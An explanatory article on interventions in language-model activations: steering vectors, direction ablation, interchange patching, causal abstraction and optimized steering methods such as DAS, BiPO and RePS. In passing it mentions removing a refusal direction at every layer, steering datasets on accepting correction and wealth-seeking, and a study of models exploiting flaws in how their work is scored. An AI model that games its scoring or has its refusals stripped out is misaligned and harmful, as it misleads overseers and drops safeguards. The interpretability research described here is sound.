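# Hand-specified and optimized interventions on language models: control versus understanding

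## What is an intervention on a model's activations?

An intervention on a language model's activations is a deliberate change to the numbers the model computes between its input and its output. The researcher runs the model on some text, changes a few of these intermediate results, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. Some people use interventions to steer a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour, use them as experiments. For example, if some internal quantity represents a sentence's sentiment, changing that quantity should change what the model then writes about the sentence.

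A researcher can choose a change to the activations based on a hypothesis about what the model represents, or use optimization to find a change that produces the desired output. Optimization often produces larger effects, but it is much harder to tell whether it has also found something the model uses when no one intervenes.

### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector that starts out as a simple lookup of the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, layer $\ell$ computes (leaving out some rescaling steps)

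$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

A *state* is the value of $h_\ell$ at one token position. A *site* is the layer and position, or set of layers and positions, where someone intervenes. Since every layer only adds, a state equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Adding a vector by hand is therefore the same kind of operation that a layer performs, which is one reason such crude edits work at all.

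The Attn term is a sum over attention heads. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term handles one position at a time. It expands the state into a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes heads as carrying information across positions and MLP layers as processing it within a position. So a word in the middle of a sentence can affect the prediction at the end only through attention heads.

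After the last layer, the model multiplies the state $h$ at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *Failure by Interference* (2025) writes this step as $\text{logits} = h W_U$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. It normalises all of them by the same amount, so the difference between two logits is exactly the log odds of one token over the other. This difference is a convenient measure of how much an intervention changes the model's answer.

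In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) generated movie reviews from one template by varying the adjective and the verb, using 85 adjectives and 8 verbs. A positive version is "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", which a model should continue with a word like "great". With "horrible" and "hated" in place of "incredible" and "enjoyed", it should continue with "terrible". Let $z$ be the logit of "terrible" minus the logit of "great". Suppose, with invented numbers, that $z$ is −4 on the positive review and +4 on the negative one. Replacing the whole positive review with the negative one then raises $z$ by 8, which is the total effect $T$.

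### Three edits

**Adding a vector.** The simplest edit pushes the state by a fixed amount, whatever the input:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is a steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A common choice for $v$ is the mean state on negative reviews minus the mean state on positive ones. Tigges and colleagues prompted a model with a glowing review and added increasingly negative multiples of a sentiment direction at the first layer. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent. They were still wary of the method, because adding a large enough vector moves activations outside their normal range.

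**Removing a direction.** Let $d$ be a vector of length one. The product $d^\top h$ measures how far the state extends along $d$, and subtracting that component leaves everything perpendicular to it untouched:

$$h \leftarrow h - d\,d^\top h.$$

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applies this formula at every layer and every position so that no later layer can restore the component. But zero is not always a neutral value. If the states of all reviews, good and bad, lie between 4 and 9 along $d$, setting the component to 0 creates a state that no review produces. Mean ablation instead replaces the component with its average over a dataset.

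**Interchanging a state or a subspace.** This edit needs two runs. The base run processes the positive review, say, and the source run the negative one. With $h_b$ and $h_s$ for their states at the same site, and a matrix $P$ whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length one, the edit is

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + P P^\top (h_s - h_b).$$

The new state matches the source inside the subspace spanned by the columns of $P$, and matches the base everywhere else. If $P$ has a single column $d$, the edit swaps one number, the component along $d$. If the columns span the whole space, the formula reduces to $h_b \leftarrow h_s$. This is whole-state patching, which involves no choice of direction and no learning.

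An example with two-number states shows how the edits differ. Let $h_b = (2, 5)$, $h_s = (-4, 1)$ and $d = (1, 0)$. Adding $-3d$ to $h_b$ gives $(-1, 5)$, removing $d$ gives $(0, 5)$, and interchanging along $d$ gives $(-4, 5)$. The last result mixes the two states, and neither run computed it. Experiments of this kind rely on such mixtures being realistic states for the model, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that researchers often don't test this assumption.

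The choice of site matters as much as the choice of edit. If a researcher copies the states at every position of one layer, the model gives exactly the source run's answer, because everything after that layer depends on those states alone. The two reviews must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Copying a single position has a smaller effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ran the movie-review pair through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model whose states have 896 numbers each. Patching only the adjective or only the verb at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the entire layer, because the other word could still affect the answer.

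### Comparing a model with an algorithm

An interchange that changes the answer shows that something at the site matters. To say what it is, researchers need a hypothesis about the computation, and the theory of causal abstraction gives them a way to state and test one. They write a small algorithm with named variables. For the reviews, it could use the adjective and the verb to set a variable called Sentiment, then output "great" or "terrible" according to its value. They then propose a counterpart for Sentiment inside the model, such as a direction at a certain site. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as changing its counterpart in the model.

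The review task is a rather weak test. If we set Sentiment to its value on the negative review, the algorithm outputs "terrible", which is also the model's output on that review. Copying the model's entire final state from that review would pass too, even though that state contains a finished answer along with whatever else the model has computed.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) work through a more demanding task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or both pairs differ. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. Let the base be (triangle, triangle; triangle, square) and the source (square, triangle; triangle, triangle). Each has one equal pair and one unequal pair, so both answers are False. Replacing the base's left-pair result with the source's makes both results "unequal",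 so the algorithm outputs True. A network that also switches to True cannot have done so by copying the source's answer, which is False. With three shapes there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that matches the algorithm on all of them.

Trained networks seldom match perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

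$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{interchanges after which model and algorithm give the same answer}}{\text{all interchanges tested}}.$$

IIA depends on which pairs of base and source inputs the researcher samples. If the two inputs in every pair are the same, the interchange changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. IIA also doesn't measure the size of the effect. On the reviews, a patch that barely tips the answer to "terrible" counts as much as one that makes "terrible" nearly certain.

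The definition does not specify what form a counterpart takes. Most studies assume it is a direction or a subspace. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this is an added assumption about how models encode information, and that causal abstraction does not require it.

### What the training of an intervention rewards

All three edits need a direction or a subspace, and there are many ways to get one. It is better to sort these methods by whether they use the model's answers after an edit than by whether they involve training. A linear probe, for example, is a classifier that predicts a label, such as positive or negative, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, and its weights define a direction. Researchers usually train it by gradient descent, but they use only states and labels, and never patch the model along the direction to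 see how it answers. A difference of means doesn't use the model's answers after an edit either, and it requires only averages, with no training.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) also trains a direction or a subspace, but it performs the interchange during training and adjusts the direction based on the model's resulting output, so the loss includes the intervention's effect. An intervention is *hand-specified* if a hypothesis or the statistics of the states determine it, and *optimized* if its parameters are trained on the output it produces while the model's weights stay frozen. By this definition, a probe direction is hand-specified even if it was found by gradient descent.

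Tanyel and Ayvaz classify training objectives by what they require of the effect $e$, the amount by which an interchange moves $z$. The total effect is $T = 8$, as in the invented example.

- A *representation-only* objective does not depend on $e$. Probes and differences of means belong here, as does principal component analysis, which looks for the direction along which states vary most.
- An *effect-seeking* objective keeps improving as $e$ grows. The loss $-e$ is the pure case. Cross-entropy, $-\log p(\text{terrible})$, behaves similarly until "terrible" has nearly all the probability. An effect of 11 gets a better score than an effect of 8, even though swapping the entire review only produces 8.
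- A *target-aimed* objective has its minimum at a chosen value. With the loss $(e - T)^2$, an effect of 11 is as bad as an effect of 5.

Copying only part of a state, along a DAS direction, often has a larger effect than copying the whole state, so an effect of 11 is possible.

The sentiment experiments give a first idea of how much the objective matters. Tigges and colleagues fitted directions to the same adjectives in the first layer of GPT2-small and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 100% for identical directions and near zero for unrelated ones. The probe and the difference of means agreed at 99%, although one was the product of training and the other of subtraction. DAS agreed with each of them at 87%, an angle of roughly 30 degrees. In a larger model, Pythia-1.4b, they then interchanged along each direction and counted how often the predicted sentiment flipped:

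| Direction | Template reviews, new adjectives | Sentences from real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 82% | 17% |
| Linear probe | 86% | 17% |
| DAS | 100% | 54% |

The probe's results are closer to those of the difference of means than to those of DAS. We can't tell from these figures why DAS does better. It may have found the model's sentiment direction more precisely, or a more effective way to change the model's answer. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS could overfit or move activations out of their usual distribution.

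Some cases are hard to classify. The gradient of $z$ with respect to the final state depends on the output, but computing it requires no intervention, so Tanyel and Ayvaz count it as representation-only. Selecting among vectors is less clear. Barez and colleagues describe how the refusal researchers computed difference-of-means vectors at many layers and token positions and kept the one that steered best. The output influenced which of these vectors they kept but not the numbers in it, whereas DAS can adjust every number in the direction.

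### Control and understanding

*Control* means changing the output as intended without doing damage. An intervention that flips the verdict on a review gives poor control if it also makes the model's prose incoherent or makes the model disparage everything else. *Understanding* means having a true statement about what the model does without intervention, such as "The model stores the sentiment of a clause at the comma that follows it, and later layers use what is stored there." "Adding this vector makes the review negative" doesn't qualify, because it describes the model with the vector added.

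An intervention can control a model's output without showing how the model works. Suppose we subtract the column of $W_U$ for "great" from the column for "terrible" and add a large multiple of the difference to the final state, just before the model outputs its verdict on a review. The logit of "terrible" rises above that of "great", and every review gets a bad verdict. The intervention doesn't involve sentiment, and it would work equally well if the model had never processed the adjective. Real steering vectors are less transparent, so it is harder to rule out that they also bypass the model's own computation. Barez and colleagues list several ways steering can succeed without revealing a mechanism: the vector may alter several features at once, interact nonlinearly with the model's ongoing computation, or work through an unintended pathway. They treat successful steering as evidence of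 causal influence, but don't call it an explanation.

Knowledge of the model does not guarantee control either. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studies whether language models, like people, take different risks after a settled gain or loss than after one that exists only on paper. In the model Gemma, a direction at layer 18 distinguishes the two situations, even on prompts unlike those used to find it. Steering along that direction did not reliably change the model's risk choices. Reversing the sign did not tend to reverse the choices either, as it should have if the push had merely been too weak. Barez and colleagues note that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests can be a poor means of control, because other components may compensate when a researcher disturbs it.

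The experiments behind the claim about commas are an example of evidence for understanding. Tigges and colleagues took real reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly and removed a DAS sentiment direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one point. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. Replacing the whole state at each comma with the average comma state lowered it by 19 points. The agreement matters because the averaging edit uses no learned direction, so its result does not depend on whether DAS found the right one.

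## How is an intervention derived from a hypothesis?

A claim like "the model represents sentiment as a direction" doesn't specify which direction. A direction in the state of a mid-sized language model consists of about 4,000 numbers, which researchers usually calculate by comparing the model's states on chosen texts. Some methods derive these numbers almost entirely from data, while others rely mostly on a theory of the model, and this affects what a successful edit can prove.

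### One pair of prompts

The simplest recipe needs only two short prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, call it activation addition. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pads the shorter one if their token counts differ. The steering vector is the difference between the states on the two prompts at some layer $\ell$:

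$$v = h_\ell(\text{Love}) - h_\ell(\text{Hate}).$$

The researcher then multiplies $v$ by a strength and adds the result to the states at the start of a new prompt. A model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but wrote a declaration of love when the vector was added.

The hypothesis is that subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts have in common and leaves mostly the property. A single pair of prompts isn't enough to check this. For example, Turner and colleagues made a wedding vector by subtracting the model's states on a blank from its states on "weddings". That difference contains everything the model computes about the word, including that it is a plural noun.

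### Averages over many pairs

Using many pairs should wash out the accidents of any one of them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built pairs from multiple-choice questions. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and the same two options, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the answer that doesn't. For a vector that represents short-sightedness, the question might be whether the model prefers $10 now or $100 next week. With $h^+_i$ and $h^-_i$ for the two states at the answer letter of question $i$, the steering vector is

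$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^+_i - h^-_i\right),$$

which is the difference of means. The researcher's hypothesis determines which answers count as short-sighted, and the data determine every number in $v$.

The vector can also pick up an unintended property. Suppose two texts with the concept have states (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two texts without it have states (1, 1) and (1, 3). The means are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so their difference is $v = (3, -1)$. The first coordinate seems to represent the concept, since it is higher for both texts that have it. The −1 comes entirely from the text with state (1, 3). Perhaps that text was a question, and the second coordinate measures how question-like a text is. If the researcher had picked a statement with state (1, 1) instead, $v$ would have been (3, 0).

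The stray −1 can even cause the entire effect. Suppose the later layers ignore the first coordinate and compute the answer from $z = -2h_2$, where $h_2$ is the second coordinate. Adding $v$ raises $z$ by 2, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model uses the concept. Adding (3, 0) and (0, −1) separately would reveal the mistake, because (3, 0) has no effect. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which components to separate, so researchers have to vary the texts instead.

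In multiple-choice data, the obvious confound is the answer letter. When Panickssery and colleagues projected the states onto two dimensions, the states always separated by letter, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, the separation by behaviour appeared abruptly at layer 10 of Llama 2 7B Chat. A difference of means from an earlier layer would therefore be a poor candidate for a refusal direction, no matter how many pairs were used to compute it.

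### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A linear probe draws a flat boundary between the states with the concept and those without it. The direction perpendicular to that boundary can serve as a steering vector. The hypothesis is that a flat boundary exists, and the data determine where it lies. If the researcher divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before training, as is common, they have to divide each of the probe's weights by the standard deviation of its coordinate to get a direction in the model's own units.

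On the four states above, a probe that leaves the widest possible gap between the classes puts its boundary at $h_1 = 2$. Its normal is (1, 0), so it avoids the confound that entered the difference of means. But suppose states with the concept have the form $(2+n, n)$ and states without it have the form $(n, n)$, where $n$ is noise that varies from text to text. If the noise has the same average in both classes, the difference of means is (2, 0). The best probe has the normal (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate removes the noise. This probe detects the concept very well, but steering along its normal also lowers the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the concept.

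The two recipes agreed almost perfectly on the sentiment of adjectives, but they don't always agree so closely. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares them on states from questions that a model either refused or answered wrongly. At the same layer, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.46. That is far above the value of about 0.02 expected by chance in 2,048 dimensions, but it corresponds to an angle of more than 60 degrees, which is too large to treat the vectors as estimates of one direction without further evidence.

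A sparse autoencoder starts without any concept in mind. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is a dictionary direction, and $f_i(h)$ is the activity of feature $i$, which is zero for most features on any given text. A person or another model reads the texts on which a feature is active and gives it a label, such as "weddings". To steer, the researcher looks up a suitable label and adds a multiple of $d_i$. The thousands of directions are derived from data before anyone names a concept, so the hypothesis affects only the choice of label. The label describes when the feature is active, and the researcher must further assume that adding $d_i$ to other states will make the model write about weddings.

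The last recipe starts from a circuit, a set of attention heads and MLP layers that together perform some task. Suppose earlier experiments indicate that one head finds the relevant name in a sentence. Leaving out rescaling, the head's attention to a position with state $h$ depends on the score $q^\top W_K h$, where $q$ is a vector computed at the attending position and $W_K$ is one of the head's weight matrices. The score rises fastest along $W_K^\top q$, so this is the direction the head reads. Researchers have derived a direction for a name's position in a sentence from the heads that read it in this way. Others start from the heads' outputs. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues, 2026), a study of steering in a particle-physics model, lists sums of these outputs among the established sources of steering vectors, alongside sparse-autoencoder features.

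With a circuit, most of the numbers come from the weights, and only $q$ comes from the prompts. The hypothesis is also much more specific, and it yields predictions that a difference of means does not. If the head carries the effect, the edit should stop working when someone disables the head or applies the edit at a position the head doesn't attend to. However, researchers usually identify circuits by intervening and watching the output, so even this recipe depends partly on the model's observed behaviour.

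### Why a success is evidence

In all of these methods, the researcher can specify the direction before seeing how it affects the output. The experiment can therefore fail, as it did for the Gemma direction that distinguished settled from unsettled gains.

An intervention is unlikely to succeed by luck. Two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in magnitude, which is under 0.02 for $n = 4{,}096$, so a vector chosen without regard to sentiment would hardly move the state along a sentiment direction. A large enough random push can still disrupt the model and change its answer, so it is better to predict the sign of the effect as well. Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector should make the model's text more positive, and subtracting it should make the text more negative.

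Turner and colleagues make a similar argument. Adding numbers to roughly chosen places in memory would make most programs produce garbage, but a language model instead writes fluently about love. They take this as evidence that the model represents properties like this one as directions and uses those directions. They consider it stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, which shows only that the information is present, but they say it establishes causality only in the contexts they examined.

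The argument seems right, within limits. Successful training guarantees that an intervention changes the output on its training examples, so its effect there is no surprise, whereas a difference of means has no such guarantee. But a success supports only the claim that *something* in the vector affects the later layers as predicted. In the worked example, the vector (3, −1) passed the test because of its second component, the −1.

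### How tuning and confounds weaken the test

Researchers rarely fix every part of an intervention in advance. The recipe gives a vector for each layer, but the researcher still has to choose the layer, the token positions and the strength. Turner and colleagues searched a grid, usually over layers 6 to 24 and strengths from 3 to 20. They also report trying different contrast pairs until they found ones that worked. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and measured the effects on the 50 held-out questions they also used to evaluate the vectors. They limited the strength because larger values made the model's free text worse.

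Picking the best of many settings inflates the measured effect. If a vector had no real effect at any of 32 layers, and the measurement errors were independent, the best layer would still appear to have an effect about two standard errors above zero. In practice the inflation is smaller, because neighbouring layers give similar results. It probably doesn't explain the results of Panickssery and colleagues, since the effects on different behaviours peaked at similar layers. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, avoided the problem by choosing the layer on separate validation questions. Comparing a vector with random directions is fair only if the random directions get the same search.

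This tuning is still far more limited than training a vector. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched over all layers and nine strengths, which gives 720 possible settings for the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. A vector trained at a single layer of the same model has 8,192 adjustable numbers. The search can find the layer and strength at which a direction works best, but it can't rotate the direction toward whatever changes the answer.

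Confounds can be hard to remove even when the researcher knows about them. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B, and "Yes" or "No", stood for the behaviour, so that these answer labels would cancel in the average. Steering still worked better for some answers than for others. The vector had more effect when the matching answer was B on a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was A on one about self-awareness. Balancing the data can remove the letter from the average vector, but it doesn't ensure that later layers respond to that vector in the same way before an A and a B. Tan and colleagues conclude that an extracted vector may not correspond to the intended concept, and that steering may sometimes work only because of such confounds.

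### What a failure could mean

If adding a direction fixed in advance does nothing, that might suggest that the model doesn't use the concept. The most detailed study of such failures is Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), released in February 2026. Braun computed difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 questions for each vector and 500 others to test it. On about a third of the test questions, the vector made the desired answer less likely relative to the other answer. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least.

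Two properties of the states used to build a vector predicted how well it worked. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences $h^+_i - h^-_i$ and their mean $v$. The other is how far apart the two classes lie along $v$, relative to their spread. For behaviours with higher values on either measure, steering had a larger average effect and had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer questions.

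Braun also divided the length of each individual difference by the length of $v$. If all the differences pointed the same way, the average ratio would be 1. It was around 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. These ratios translate directly into agreement. Write $\delta_i$ for the individual differences and $\theta_i$ for their angles to $v$. Since $v$ is the mean of the $\delta_i$,

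$$\|v\| = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\delta_i\|\cos\theta_i,$$

so the average cosine, weighted by length, is one divided by the ratio. It is about 0.5 for the best behaviours and below 0.25 for the worst.

Part of the link with effect size is arithmetic. When the differences disagree, they cancel and leave a shorter $v$. Braun added $v$ at its natural length, so these behaviours also got a weaker push. How often steering moved answers the wrong way is better evidence, because a weak push in the right direction should still help slightly. For the six most steerable behaviours, this happened on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions, depending on how Braun worded the training prompts. For the six least steerable, it happened on around half, which is about chance.

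The comparison of prompt wordings makes it hard to identify any one vector as *the* direction for a behaviour. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no kind of prompt was clearly better at steering, so two nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar average effects. When the prompts had instructions and no answer letter, the differences from individual pairs agreed so well that ten pairs were enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the final vector for most behaviours, but these vectors steered no better than the others. The differences may have agreed because the instructions were alike, and not because the behaviour has a single direction.

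Braun's explanation is that many behaviours are not well approximated by one direction, so no constant vector can steer them reliably. A second possibility is that a good direction exists and the recipe misses it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested this in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, using artificial states whose true direction they had chosen. They computed a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of $v$ divided by the total variance within the two classes. Across the artificial datasets, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely $v$ matched the true direction. In six real models and 38 datasets, it had a correlation of 0.76 with how well steering worked. Some steering failures may therefore come from estimating the direction badly, though Bhattarai and Alhanai note that their evidence is correlational and that a third factor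 could explain both results.

More data of the same kind would probably not help. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99. But a stable vector can still be wrong: if questions were more common among the texts without the concept, as in the worked example, a larger sample would only estimate the unwanted component more precisely.

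Robertson and colleagues defend a third explanation, that researchers often test the wrong layers and strengths. Many evaluations use one layer and a few strengths for every concept, so a concept that needs other settings appears impossible to steer. They allowed 50 trials for each of 20 concepts and found that some could be steered at a wide range of settings, others only in a narrow one. To find good layers, it helped to measure how well differences at the end of the prompt agreed before any steering. When the search was restricted to the 15 layers with the most agreement, getting within 5% of the best result took an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7. The restriction also reduces the tuning problem, because the choice of settings then depends partly on the states instead of only on the output. It noticeably hurt steering in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept.

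Some concepts remained difficult to steer even with this search. For these, different prompts tended to give similar directions on the same question, but the direction changed from one question to the next. Robertson and colleagues found a correlation of −0.46 between this variation and the best steering result. The correlation is only moderate, but it supports Braun's explanation for at least some concepts. A failure after this search is much stronger evidence than a failure at one layer and one strength, because poor settings can no longer fully explain it.

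### Steering how a model reasons

Despite these problems, difference-of-means vectors remain useful for exploring new behaviours. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) applied them to small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. These models often express uncertainty, test an idea on an example, or backtrack (abandon one approach for another).

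Venhoff and colleagues collected reasoning chains for 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the sentences by behaviour. For backtracking, they averaged the states over each labelled passage and the token just before it, to include the point where the model changes course. Subtracting the average over the whole dataset gave one candidate vector per layer. To choose among them, they used gradients to estimate how much adding each vector would change the next-token prediction, ignoring early layers whose vectors mostly reflected particular words. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 in an 8-billion-parameter model and layer 29 in a 14-billion-parameter one.

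On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors increased backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and example testing, and subtracting them reduced these behaviours. The choice of layer was based on how much the next token changed, not on whether backtracking increased, so the prediction could still have failed.

It is less clear what the vectors represent. Backtracking usually follows a failed attempt, so the average state may also reflect the difficulty of the task or the model's position in a long chain of reasoning. GPT-4o also labelled the sentences in the evaluation. If the vector mainly made the model write phrases like "Wait, let me try something else", GPT-4o might count them as backtracking even if the model's reasoning didn't change.

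## How does gradient descent find an intervention?

With a difference of means, the researcher first computes a direction and then finds out whether adding it changes the answer. Optimization reverses the order. The researcher decides what the model should output after the edit, and gradient descent adjusts the edit until the model does so. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the model's weights.
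2. Choose a site and a formula for the edit, and leave some numbers in the formula open. In $h \leftarrow h + v$, the open numbers are the entries of $v$.
3. Run the model on a training example with the edit in place, and compute a loss that measures how far the output is from the desired one.
4. Use backpropagation, which works backwards from the output with the chain rule, to calculate how the loss depends on each open number. Then shift each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

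The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 over many examples. The gradient passes back through every layer after the site, so it depends on what those layers respond to.

The earlier toy model computes its answer from $z = -2h_2$, and its difference of means was (3, −1). If we train $v$ to raise $z$, starting from (0, 0), the gradient of $z$ with respect to $v$ is always (0, −2), so ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1 give $v = (0, -2)$ and raise $z$ by 4. The first coordinate stays at 0 because it has no effect on $z$. Training also uses no information about the concept. If the second coordinate measures how question-like a text is, the trained vector changes the answer by making the text seem less like a question, and we could not tell this from the loss.

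The methods differ in how many numbers they leave open, from a few thousand for a single vector to a whole second network.

### Training a single vector

A trained steering vector has as many open numbers as the state, which is 4,096 in a typical 7-billion-parameter model. The simplest loss is the one used to train language models in the first place. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, used 72 instructions per concept, each with an ordinary response and a second response that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept, such as "terms related to apple trees". For an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ with the concept, the language-modelling loss is

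$$L = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i};\; h \leftarrow h + \alpha v).$$

At each position, the model receives the correct earlier tokens and predicts the next one. This is called teacher forcing, and it means a single run gives the loss for the whole response.

Vectors trained with the strength $\alpha$ fixed at 1 hardly steer at all, so Wu and colleagues drew a random strength at each training step and searched for the best one afterwards. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train $\alpha$ together with $v$. This is difficult because the edit multiplies the two, so a small change in $v$ has a large effect when $\alpha$ is large, and vice versa. They show that as models get wider, with $n$ numbers in each state, the learning rate for $v$ should shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the rate for $\alpha$ should grow roughly like $\sqrt{n}$.

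Another family of losses compares two responses. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) begins with a failure of difference-of-means vectors built from multiple-choice answers. The researchers asked Llama 2 whether to keep some buried gold secret, forced the answer "(A)", which meant keeping it, and added the wealth-seeking vector. The model still recommended honesty in the text that followed. If the state at the letter A doesn't determine what the model writes next, averaging such states may give a poor vector.

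Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), trains on full responses. Each example has a question $q$, a response $r_T$ that shows the target behaviour and a response $r_O$ that shows the opposite. The quantity of interest is how much the vector favours the first over the second, relative to the unedited model:

$$\Delta(v) = \log\frac{p(r_T \mid q; v)}{p(r_T \mid q)} - \log\frac{p(r_O \mid q; v)}{p(r_O \mid q)}.$$

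At each step, a random sign $s$, either +1 or −1, determines whether the model runs with $v$ added or subtracted. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s\,\beta\,\Delta(s v)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. Training starts at $v = 0$, where $\Delta = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the vector makes $r_T$ more likely by a factor of $e^3$ and $r_O$ less likely by a factor of $e^2$, then $\Delta = 5$ and the loss is 0.47. At $\Delta = 50$ it is below 0.01. A larger effect always lowers the loss, so BiPO is effect-seeking, although the gains become tiny.

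The random sign makes the vector more useful, because one vector can then strengthen or weaken a behaviour. But it also means that a reversal under subtraction is no longer the real test it is for a difference of means. BiPO trains the vector to reverse, so on inputs similar to the training data, a reversal shows little more than that the training worked.

Wu and colleagues think BiPO is too cautious because it compares the edited model with the original one. Suppose the goal is to make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge when it answers programming questions. The original model finds such answers extremely unlikely, and an objective tied to that model discourages large departures from it. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops the original probabilities from the ratio. With $y^c$ for the response that contains the concept and $y$ for the ordinary one, it computes

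$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c \mid x;\, h + \alpha v) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x;\, h + \alpha v).$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y^c|$ and $|y|$ stops long responses from dominating. The original model still affects the weight $\beta^+$, which is the gap between its log probabilities for $y$ and $y^c$, with a minimum of 1. An unlikely response therefore gets more weight.

RePS also treats suppression differently. Instead of subtracting $v$, it removes the state's component along $v$ whenever that component is positive:

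$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\max(0,\, h^\top v)}{\|v\|^2}\, v.$$

A second term, $\Delta^-$, has the same form with the two responses swapped, and rewards the ordinary response under this edit. The full loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-)$. Unlike BiPO's loss, the suppression term can improve only if $v$ overlaps with something in the model's own states, because removing a component does nothing unless the state has one. This gives RePS some connection to what the model represents, though those states come from text that the researcher supplied.

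Training can also work with very little data. In 2025, Dunefsky and Cohan introduced vectors trained on a single example, by raising the probability of a desired completion and lowering that of an undesired one. A completion of 20 tokens gives a loss with 20 terms, while $v$ has thousands of entries, so many vectors should fit about equally well. The vector that training finds depends on details such as the starting point and the learning rate. Later work has constrained the choice in different ways. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes a single vector trained on 108 examples of a model exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026), which studies models that also take images, uses one example but adds a penalty that guides the vector toward an anchor.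 The anchor is the difference between the encodings of the original image and one reconstructed from the model's own caption, so a hand-specified quantity constrains an optimized one. *YaPO* (2026) uses preference training like BiPO's to learn sparse vectors, in the hope that they are easier to interpret than dense ones.

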